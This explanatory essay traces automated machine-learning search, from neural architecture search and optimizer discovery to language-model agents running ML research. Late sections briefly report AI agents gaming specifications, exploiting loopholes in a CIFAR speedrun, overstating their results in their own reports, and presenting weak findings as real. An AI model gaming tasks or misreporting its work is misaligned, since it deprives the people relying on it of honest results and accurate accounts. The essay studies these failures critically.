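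Other researchers are extending the method to new cases. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) studies hybrids of attention and state-space layers. It reports that the first formal proof of transfer across widths, also from 2026, covers only simple linear networks. *μpscaling small models* (2026) applies transfer to models that researchers enlarge after training, and warns that transfer may be less reliable for some tasks and architectures than for others.

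The main alternative to μP is to find the best learning rate for several small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the large model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published such formulas for the learning rate and batch size. They can work well, but Kalra and Barkeshli note that fitting the curve requires searches that take a lot of computation, and that the curve may not hold beyond the sizes tested. Lingle wrote in 2024 that μP was not yet widely used, although some models, including xAI's Grok-1, had been trained with it.

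## Has automated search found better neural networks than people have?

Tuning software usually adjusts the settings of a network that people have designed. Neural architecture search, another branch of AutoML, searches for the design itself. Researchers have worked on it since at least the late 1980s (White, Safari and colleagues, *Neural Architecture Search*, 2022), but it drew wide attention only after two Google researchers, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, applied it to modern networks in 2016. For a few years it produced some of the best image-recognition networks. In language processing, it has found useful components but nothing that has replaced the transformer.

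### The three parts of a search

The search space is the set of designs that the software can choose from. Common ones contain anything from a few thousand designs to more than 10²⁰. The search strategy decides which design to try next, and the performance estimate scores it, ideally without training it in full. The goal is to find the architecture a that minimises

L_val(w\*(a), a)

where w\*(a) stands for the weights that a has after training, and L_val is the validation loss.

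People design the search space, which limits what the software can discover. If they build in many good decisions, the software finds a strong network quickly but is unlikely to find a new kind. A search over recurrent networks, for example, could not have produced the transformer, because every candidate processes text one word at a time.

### How Zoph and Le's search worked

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. Their first candidates were convolutional networks for sorting the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Each layer of such a network slides small filters across the image, and each filter combines a pixel with its neighbours. The search repeats four steps:

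1. The controller, a small LSTM, writes a design as a list of choices. For each layer it picks a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers that feed into it.
2. A GPU trains the network for 50 passes through 45,000 photographs.
3. The software tests the network on 5,000 other photographs. The reward is the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed.
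4. The software adjusts the controller so that it becomes more likely to repeat the choices that earned high rewards.

The filter choices alone allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions of each layer, so there are 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible networks with 15 layers.

The fourth step is reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward. The software adjusts the controller's parameters in the direction

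average of (R − b) × ∇ log P

where R is a design's reward, b is a running average of earlier results, and P is the probability that the controller gave to that design. The term ∇ log P is the direction that raises this probability fastest. Suppose b is 0.75. A network with 92% accuracy earns 0.92³ = 0.779, which is above b, so its choices become more likely. One with 90% accuracy earns 0.729, so its choices become less likely.

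With some human help, Zoph and Le's automated search came close to the best human-designed network for classifying photographs, but didn't beat it. They trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best design had 39 layers and an error rate of 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error rate to 3.65%. A comparable hand-designed network, from a family called DenseNet, had an error rate of 3.74%, but the best DenseNet reached 3.46%.

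The language result looked like a clearer win for automated search. Zoph and Le searched for a new recurrent cell, the unit that updates a recurrent network's state, and tested it on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The usual score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The new cell scored 62.4, while the best human design scored 66.0. The model that scored 62.4 had more than twice as many parameters as the human design, but a version of about equal size still scored 64.0.

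Google publicised the method in May 2017 under the name "AutoML". In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, Le and Zoph (2017) hoped it would let non-experts create networks for their own needs.

The lead in language did not last. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used Google's Bayesian tuner on both the machine-designed cell and the ordinary LSTM, with 24 million parameters each. The LSTM scored 58.3 on Penn Treebank and the machine-designed cell 59.7 (lower is better). On Wikitext-2, a text collection about twice as large, the scores were 65.9 and 69.8. However, the LSTM's 58.3 came from a four-layer network, while they tested the machine-designed cell with only one layer. With one layer each, the two were nearly level on Penn Treebank.

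*Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs* (2017) points out that Zoph and Le tuned their own model carefully but never tuned a standard LSTM as carefully. Later evidence also favours the human design. *NAS-Bench-NLP* (2020), which covers thousands of recurrent designs, found that the LSTM and a simpler relative, the GRU, were generally among the best, although a few unfamiliar designs did about as well.

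### From 22,400 GPU-days to four

The first CIFAR-10 search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. Few laboratories could afford that much computing, so researchers looked for methods that needed less.

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) shrank the search space in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. Their controller designs only a small module called a cell, and people decide how many copies to stack. The controller builds a cell in five rounds. In each round, it picks two inputs, an operation for each input, and a way to combine the results. It designs one cell that keeps the image the same size and another that halves its height and width. Because the cells work with images of any size, the team could search on CIFAR-10 and then use the result on ImageNet, the much larger collection used to train AlexNet.

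The search took 500 GPUs four days. Zoph and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for its faster GPUs, it was about seven times as efficient as the first search. The resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of ImageNet test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design. An unpublished human design had also reached 82.7%, but NASNet needed 44% fewer multiplications and additions per image.

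Even this search trained every candidate from scratch and then threw away its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that avoids this waste. ENAS builds one large network in which each candidate is a path. Candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights, so training one also partly trains the others. The software alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller, then retrains the winning design from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU.

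Sharing weights makes the scores less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that no candidate can perform its best with weights that must also suit all the others. The design that scores best with shared weights may therefore not be the best after proper training.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, got rid of the controller. At each connection in the cell, their method runs all the possible operations and mixes the results:

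output = Σ softmax(α)ₒ × o(x)

Here x is the input, o is one of the operations and α holds an adjustable score for each operation. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, as it does in attention. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three operations give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights change smoothly as the scores change, the software can use calculus to improve the scores, as ordinary training does with a network's parameters. It alternates between adjusting α to lower the validation loss and adjusting the network's parameters to lower the training loss. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest weights, deletes the rest and retrains the network.

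When Liu and colleagues adjusted α and the parameters on the same data, instead of using separate validation data, they found worse networks than random search did.

| Search | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76% |

The GPUs differed, and the figures leave out the computation used to train the final network. The errors are not quite comparable either, because the last three networks were trained with cutout, which hides a random square of each training image. Without cutout, the same NASNet had an error rate of 3.41%, so most of its lead over the 2016 network came from a training method that people had invented.

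### EfficientNet

The best-known success in vision is EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le released in 2019. They searched for a small network using a score that combines accuracy with cost:

score = accuracy × (operations ÷ target)^−0.07

If a network needs twice the target number of operations, the formula multiplies its accuracy by about 0.95. The winning design used roughly a tenth as many operations as ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network, and was about one percentage point more accurate on ImageNet.

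Tan and Le then enlarged the network the search had found, using a rule they devised themselves. Each step up multiplies the number of layers by 1.2, their width by 1.1 and the image's height and width by 1.15. Each step therefore multiplies the number of operations by about 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.9. The largest version got 84.3% of ImageNet images right, matching the best network of the time with about an eighth of the parameters.

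In 2021 Irwan Bello and colleagues at Google trained the hand-designed ResNet with newer methods and scaled it with a better rule. Their networks roughly matched EfficientNet's accuracy and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on TPUs. EfficientNet needed fewer operations, but of a kind that accelerators run inefficiently.

### Was it the search, or the space and the recipe?

By then, several groups had questioned how much the search contributed. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) ran random search in the DARTS search space, using ASHA to stop poor candidates early. They tried more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days, and the best had an average error of 3.03%. Their own run of DARTS, which took about the same computing time, reached 2.78%. Combining random search with shared weights gave an error of 2.85%. On Penn Treebank, this method slightly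 beat DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7, but a difference this small means little, because a second run with different random numbers got a worse score of 56.5.

DARTS kept a small lead over random search on photographs. But earlier papers had made random search look much weaker than it was, partly because they tested very few random designs, and the ENAS team tried only one. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to repeat its search exactly.

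*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods with an even weaker baseline, the average of eight random designs from each method's own search space. On CIFAR-10, one of the five image collections tested, the largest gain over that average was 0.69 percentage points. Several methods did worse than the average on at least one collection.

Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. The worst was 96.18% accurate and the best 97.56%, so a search could gain little. Training the networks for longer and with techniques such as cutout changed accuracy by more than three points. With the best training method, the best of eight random designs came within 0.25 points of the record. Even when they filled the search space with deliberately poor operations, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Most of the credit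 for the networks' accuracy seems to belong to the people who designed the overall layout and the training method.

One part of that recipe did come from a search. Google's AutoAugment, from 2018, used a controller to choose ways of distorting training images. A year later, much the same team got similar or better results with RandAugment, which picks the distortions at random and leaves only two settings to tune.

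### Harder problems and shared tests

Defenders of architecture search replied that CIFAR-10 was too easy a test. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, searched for ImageNet networks that had to run within a fixed time on a phone. Their largest search space had about 10⁴³ designs. The search found networks with an average accuracy of 76.6%, while the best of 50 random designs averaged 74.6% and the best of 250 reached 74.9%. One search took about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random designs, so the search was clearly worth running in this case.

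The gain in the same experiment was limited, since MobileNetV3, the existing network on which Bender and colleagues based the search space, already scored 76.5%. They also re-examined two earlier machine-designed networks and concluded that some of the reported improvement came from better training settings and some from better architectures.

The other response was to build standard benchmarks. For NAS-Bench-101, researchers trained all 423,624 designs in a small search space and published the results as a table. Anyone can test a search method by looking up scores instead of training networks. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) followed with 15,625 designs, many of them duplicates in practice. These tables remove differences in training recipe, so researchers can compare search methods fairly and with little computation.

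Benchmarks also made it easy to develop search methods that do well on them but poorly elsewhere. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (Mehta, White and colleagues, 2022) compared five search methods on 25 combinations of search space and task. Local search, which keeps making small changes to the best design so far, ranked first on the two popular benchmarks but did slightly worse than random search on the others. An evolutionary method had the best average rank overall, yet it lost to random search in three cases. Researchers still rely on the two popular benchmarks, and *From Regression to Inference* (2026) uses both. These benchmarks consist of small image networks, so results on them offer little guidance on how to design a large language model.

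### Searching for a better transformer

In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le applied evolutionary search to the transformer. Such a search keeps a population of designs, copies a good one with a random change, trains the copy and discards weaker designs. They started from the original transformer and trained candidates for longer only if they did well early. The result, the Evolved Transformer, combines attention with convolutions. They reported that it matched the big 2017 transformer at English–German translation with 37.6% fewer parameters, and that a version with 7 million parameters beat a transformer of the same size by 0.7 BLEU.

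Other researchers had less success with the Evolved Transformer. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase with the same settings. Most made no meaningful difference, and the Evolved Transformer ended pretraining with a slightly higher loss than the ordinary transformer. They did not tune the settings for each design, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

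In 2021, So and colleagues tried again with Primer. This time the search could rearrange basic mathematical operations instead of choosing among ready-made layers. Two of the changes it found produced most of the improvement. The transformer's feed-forward network sets negative numbers to zero, and Primer also squares the positive ones, so −1, 2 and 3 become 0, 4 and 9. The other change is a small convolution that mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the two tokens before it. The team reported that a Primer model with 500 million parameters matched a standard transformer using about a quarter of the compute.

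There is less independent evidence for Primer. Programmers competing to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible adopted its squared function, which is about 1% to 2% better than the usual alternative, according to a note in their code. That gain is far smaller than a fourfold saving, though the test covers only one of Primer's two main changes.

AutoML-Zero, by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google in 2020, gave the search software almost no human design to start from. The search began with empty programs and added simple operations, such as adding or multiplying vectors. It rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them, ideas that were already decades old. On a simplified version of CIFAR-10, its best program was slightly more accurate than a hand-designed two-layer network.

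A later Google search started from an existing method instead. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues began with AdamW, a version of the Adam training algorithm, and evolved a new one called Lion. For each weight, Lion works out

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

where g is the current gradient, which shows how the loss changes with that weight, and m is a running average of earlier gradients. Lion ignores the size of c and uses only its sign, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from weight decay. Adam stores two running averages per weight and Lion stores one. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that saves 28 GB of memory if each number takes four bytes.

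The search that produced the optimizer Lion used about 3,000 TPU-days, and people then simplified the winning program by hand. Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the compute for pretraining some image models to as little as a fifth. For language models, they found that it performed similarly to Adam or better.

Lion did less well in later tests. In 2023 Jean Kaddour and colleagues compared it with a well-run baseline on language models, and its advantage disappeared. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford carefully tuned Lion, AdamW and several other algorithms on language models. The fastest algorithms, which did not include Lion, were only about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters and 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

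### The dispute over energy

The Evolved Transformer became famous for its supposed carbon emissions. In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated that the search that found it had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel. Many people later quoted this figure as the emissions from training one ordinary language model.

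In 2021, David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, published a correction that put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than Strubell and colleagues had estimated. Strubell's team had assumed average American data centres and ordinary GPUs, while Google had used TPUs in an efficient data centre, which accounted for a factor of about five. Strubell's team had also assumed that the search trained full-sized models, when it had used much smaller ones, which accounted for a factor of nearly 19.

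Patterson's team included So, Liang and Le, who had created the Evolved Transformer. The team therefore had an interest in the answer, but it also had records that outsiders lacked. It reported that the search used 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 1,287 for training GPT-3. A search of this size would save more energy than it used if it cut the energy needed for one such training run by even 1%.

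### What ended up in widely used models

The discoveries from automated search that spread in language models are small parts that fit into a transformer without other changes. The most common is probably Swish, a function that multiplies a number x by 1/(1 + e^−x). Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le found it by search in 2017. Meta's Llama models and many other open language models use it in their feed-forward networks. People had already proposed the same function, so the search mainly showed that it was worth using.

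NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models use Primer's squared function. MosaicML trained its MPT-7B language model with Lion in 2023, and Google has used Lion to train a system that predicts clicks on search ads. Adam and its variants remain much more common. In vision, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 became standard choices where computing power is limited, as on phones.

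## Can language-model agents take over the search for better models?

Most architecture searches choose from options that people listed in advance. A language-model agent can instead edit the training program. It can change a learning rate, as a tuner would, but it can also add a new kind of layer, rewrite the training algorithm or delete a useless step. It also starts with knowledge from the papers and code in its training data, whereas a tuner such as TPE starts with only a list of settings and their ranges.

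This freedom brings new problems. An edited program can crash, run out of memory or get a good score because of a bug. An agent also usually has to work from a written log of its past trials, while a classical tuner keeps an exact statistical summary of them.

### Autoresearch and the AutoML objection

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees and later the head of AI at Tesla, drew wide attention to this approach with a small system called autoresearch. It gives an agent the 630-line program that trains a small language model. One cycle has four steps:

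1. The agent reads the best version of the program so far and the results of earlier experiments.
2. It changes the code.
3. The computer runs the new program for five minutes.
4. If the trained model's validation loss beats the previous best, the agent keeps the change. If not, it goes back to the earlier version.

The agent is not allowed to change the data, the test or the five-minute time limit, so a change can help either by making the model learn more from each batch or by letting it train on more batches in that time.

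Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, they made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, ran autoresearch overnight on a company model and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments. Neither result shows how well an ordinary tuner would have done with the same computing time.

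Critics told Karpathy that this was little more than AutoML, which has run loops of automated experiments for years. Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. The loop is the same, but using a language model to propose the changes is new. Researchers can measure whether the model's proposals are better than a tuner's.

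Like ordinary AutoML, autoresearch is not self-improvement in the strict sense, because the agent itself stays the same.

### Agents against classical tuners

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison on Karpathy's training program. Each trial trained a model with about 50 million parameters for five minutes. Each of nine methods got 24 hours on one GPU, enough for roughly 300 full trials, and they repeated every search with three random seeds.

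Four of the methods were classical: random search, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES. Two were versions of LLAMBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation in which a language model predicts the results of untried settings. One agent could change only the 14 settings that the tuners adjusted, including the number of layers, the batch size and four learning rates. Another agent could edit the code freely, as in autoresearch. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model.

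The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and the original program scored about 0.991. Most searches used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that fits on the same GPU as the experiments, but the team also tried stronger models in the code-editing agent and in Centaur.

| Method | Mean best score | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
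|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
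| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

Memory failures explain much of LLAMBO's poor performance. A deep model with large batches needs more memory than the GPU has, so the trial crashes and yields no useful score. TPE and CMA-ES soon learned to avoid such settings, but the two versions of LLAMBO kept choosing them about as often as random search did. The software is partly responsible, because the Optuna version left failed trials out of the data the language model used for its predictions.

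The agent with 14 settings had the opposite problem. It almost never ran out of memory, because it stayed close to where it began. Its average step between trials was about a seventh the size of TPE's, and it finished barely ahead of the original program.

The gaps at the top of the table are very small. TPE beat the Opus agent by 0.0002, about a tenth of the typical difference between seeds, so the two are effectively tied. Centaur beat TPE by 0.0029, a little more than twice the standard error of that difference. With only three runs per method, this is suggestive but far from conclusive. The best result lowered the original program's loss by less than 2%.

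In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal, the current state of CMA-ES and a list of recent results, and can substitute its own settings, which Qwen3.5-27B did every time. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit a GPU's matrix units, and switched every layer to short-range attention, which saves memory. The trial set a new best score for that search. CMA-ES receives only scores, so it can't account for such effects before a trial runs.

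Centaur did not always do better when the language model handled more of the trials. Its score worsened to 0.9902 when Qwen3.5-27B handled 80% of them. Centaur reached 0.9744 over two runs when a language model with only 0.8 billion parameters handled 10% of the trials, almost the same as with Opus 4.6. It is therefore unclear how much of Centaur's gain depends on the language model's knowledge.

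The comparison counts only training time, not the time the language models took to write their proposals. But the agents also had no internet access or other tools, which Karpathy had named as an advantage. Stronger models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Replacing Qwen3.5-27B with Opus 4.6 improved the code-editing agent from 0.9814 to 0.9770, so a current model might well beat TPE. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Qwen3.5-27B, so a stronger model won't necessarily improve the result.

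### Do agents do more than tune?

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) argues that language-model agents can take over the search for better models. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out 10,469 experiments in 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. For each experiment, an agent picked a pretrained network to process the video frames, a second network to combine them over time, and the training settings. In the 838 experiments Li analysed, all from after the last bug fix, the choice of the two networks explained 94% of the variance in scores.

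That figure overstates how inventive the agents were. When Li gave each combination of networks the same number of experiments, the figure fell to 50%. Most of the effect came from picking one pretrained network out of six. Among experiments that used the best of the six, the choice of the second network explained only 3.5% of the variance. The analysis also measures how much a choice matters, not how well the agents choose. Li repeated it on a second dataset with randomly chosen designs, and architecture explained 75% of the variance there too.

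A more relevant comparison is with random search, whose best score after 50 experiments was 0.965, compared with 0.985 for the agents. Both scores are hard to interpret because they are higher than 0.9245, which Li gives as the best result of the whole project. The agents once went beyond the listed options by combining three of the pretrained networks, and the best of these designs ranked tenth.

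The agents were good at fixing crashes, repairing 52 of 64 on the first attempt. They did not catch bugs that didn't crash the program. One bug loaded the wrong data split, so 8,730 experiments used test examples that had leaked from training. Because of another, the program did not use the loss function the agents chose. People had to find and fix both bugs.

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of two agents that used the same language model. One could change anything in a version of Karpathy's program, and the other could change only the hyperparameters. On English text, the hyperparameter-only agent lowered the loss from 1.153 to 1.147 bits per byte, while the agent with full freedom reached 1.123, so architecture changes accounted for about 81% of the gain. On text descriptions of molecules, the hyperparameter-only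 agent did better, probably because the original architecture already suited such short, simple strings.

So an agent can gain from changing the architecture, at least on English text. But the changes that worked were mostly known ones, such as letting several attention heads share keys and values. The experiments were also small, with models of about 8.6 million parameters and three to five searches for each condition. On English text, the agent's advantage over random architecture search was not statistically significant.

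Agents and older search methods may work best together. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model designs a network, divides it into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each slot. An evolutionary search then looks for the best combination. The language model's designs improved quickly and then levelled off, but the evolutionary search usually improved them further. On a task called Spherical, the search cut the error rate from 45.1% to 38.7%. The full system beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks, although the main comparison used only one run per task.

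### ASI-ARCH

In the most ambitious of these projects, agents design new architectures. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-ARCH, a system that designs forms of linear attention, one of the fixed-size-state methods used in hybrid models. The paper's first version was titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery".

The search started from DeltaNet, a human design whose state is a matrix S. After each token, DeltaNet updates it like this:

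S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, and β sets the size of the correction. Sk is what the memory currently returns for that key. Suppose it returns 3 and the new value is 5. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, DeltaNet returns 5 after the update. The simplest linear attention would add the new value to the old one and return 8.

ASI-ARCH repeats four steps:

1. A "researcher" agent receives one of the ten best designs so far, four other good designs and relevant notes from human papers. It writes the code for a new design and explains the idea behind it.
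2. Other checks reject designs that are too similar to earlier ones or that contain obvious errors.
3. An "engineer" agent trains a model with 20 million parameters and repairs the code if it crashes.
4. An "analyst" agent compares the result with those of related designs and records the lessons for later rounds.

Each design's score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1. Two depend on how far the design beats DeltaNet on loss and on test accuracy. The third is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance.

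The system ran 1,773 of these experiments. About three-quarters of the designs passed the first round by beating DeltaNet, which suggests the standard was not very demanding. The team retrained about 150 of them with 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art and tested five with 1.3 billion parameters. The work took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Zoph and Le's first search used roughly 27 times as many, on much older GPUs.

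| Model with 1.3 billion parameters | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points overall, while Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by 0.34. But most of the best design's gain came from tests that the system had used to choose designs, where it gained 1.52 points, compared with only 0.25 on new tests.

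DeltaNet also trained 20% to 50% faster than the five finalists, which needed 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet might have closed some of the performance gap if they had trained for the same time instead.

The language-model judge is another weak point. Its scale fixed DeltaNet at 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, at 10. In the final tests, Gated DeltaNet had a slightly lower loss than DeltaNet, but its accuracy was 0.58 points lower. The judge's influence also grew during the search, because the formula gives diminishing credit for further improvements in loss and accuracy. The team trained the finalists to check them, so the judge could steer the search but not decide the final results.

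About half of the ideas came from papers written by people. The team condensed around 100 papers on linear attention into some 150 notes, and a language model later traced where each part of each design came from. It attributed 51.7% to the papers, 38.2% to lessons from earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, only 6.6% of the ideas were original. In a shorter run, notes that GPT-5.5 compiled from human research worked about as well as the ones people had prepared, so people no longer have to prepare them by hand.

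The strongest evidence that ASI-ARCH found something useful is that its designs helped improve other architectures. The system turned its best designs into general rules and applied them to three other linear-time models, which improved by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. These tests used models with 340 million parameters, and the study does not show that the designs can compete with an ordinary transformer.

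### A team of sixteen agents

In October 2026, Liu, An and colleagues tried a more selective approach in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They set up 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra, and gave each a profile from a different field, such as dynamical systems or adaptive filtering. Each agent kept private notes and read a shared record of everyone's results. Two reviewer agents checked each proposal before the team used any compute on training.

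To decide which agent would propose the next experiment, the software used the rule

score = recent average reward + c × √(log N ÷ n)

where N is the total number of recent turns, n is that agent's share of them, and c sets how much to favour agents that have had few turns. An agent with one recent turn gets twice the bonus of one with four, so an unlucky start does not shut it out.

The team trained 63 designs in 80 rounds. The best, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector to the matrix memory of an existing model, Gated DeltaNet-2. The vector holds information that applies to every query. One agent introduced the vector, and others refined it. A version that updated the matrix before the vector predicted text better but got worse at retrieval. Another agent then changed the mechanism itself, not just its settings, by reversing the order so that the vector corrects what it can and the matrix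 learns only the remaining error.

The new design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category at 1.3 billion parameters and equal training compute. Average accuracy rose from 52.65% to 54.53% on common-sense questions and from 32.52% to 33.41% on retrieval from real text. The comparison is fairer than ASI-ARCH's because slower designs got less training text. The gains are still modest. The best human result on the common-sense questions was 53.90%, from an older design, so the new design led by only 0.63 points.

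The team's setup seems to have mattered. On a combined measure of improvement with 150-million-parameter models, the full team scored 1.04. It scored 0.54 without the different backgrounds, 0.56 without private notes, and 0.76 when every agent got equal turns. Each score comes from a single search, so luck could explain part of the differences.

### Can agents invent a new method?

In contests to train a small network as fast as possible, agents can do very well without new ideas by combining and tuning known techniques. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 set a record for training a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but also exploited loopholes in the task. The company Prime Intellect ran a similar contest on a small GPT-2-style model and cut off internet access so agents could not copy other people's entries. The results varied greatly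 between language models, but no agent produced a fundamentally new method.

Some human contributions to the GPT-2 contest were deeper ideas. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a training algorithm that came from original research in 2024 and cut training time by 21%. Karpathy's program already used Muon when the autoresearch agent began, and the agent's 20 changes together cut its training time by 11%. The two figures come from different models, so they are only roughly comparable.

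Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether agents could find a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Agents were free to find a different method, and they ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in GPU time.

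GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' reports also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method. They already had information about that method, so their results are weak evidence of whether agents can invent such methods.

The standard was high because Epoch AI picked a human idea that had worked. Many human researchers would presumably also have failed to match it. The test also covered only one method, which is too little to show how agents would do on other problems.

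Other evaluators have sent AI-written papers to conferences, but conference review is unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to review the results. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for the language model and additional money for GPUs.

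The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started well, with ideas close to the authors' own, but then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished early and spent less than half of the language-model budget.

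The agents asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times, and none of these internal reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later pointed out. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, although they needed a better experiment.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that alone would hardly explain the low scores on clarity and basic experimental design. Two papers are a very small sample, and the models are changing fast. In November 2026 the research group METR reported that models' AI R&D capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model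 capabilities are improving rapidly*).

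## How much do AI-written programs speed up existing chips?

Agents have done poorly at open-ended research, partly because a weak experiment can still get a good test score. A faster kernel is much easier to check, since a computer can test whether it gives the same answers as the old one in less time.

### Why chips run below their peak speed

Epoch AI assumes that most training reaches only 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. Part of the loss comes from failed jobs and slow links between chips, and part arises inside kernels, when the arithmetic units wait for data. Kernel programmers have three main ways to shorten this wait.

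Programs that multiply large matrices split them into tiles, because a whole matrix does not fit in the small, fast memory next to the chip's arithmetic units. To calculate a b-by-b tile of the answer, the chip reads b rows of one matrix and b columns of the other. If the matrices are n wide, that takes 2bn reads and 2b²n operations, or b operations per number read. With 8-bit numbers, NVIDIA's Rubin needs about 910 operations per number read to reach its peak speed, so tiles 100 wide would limit it to about 11% of that peak if every read came from main memory. Wider tiles need fewer reads but take up more fast memory, so the best size depends on the chip and on the shapes of the matrices.

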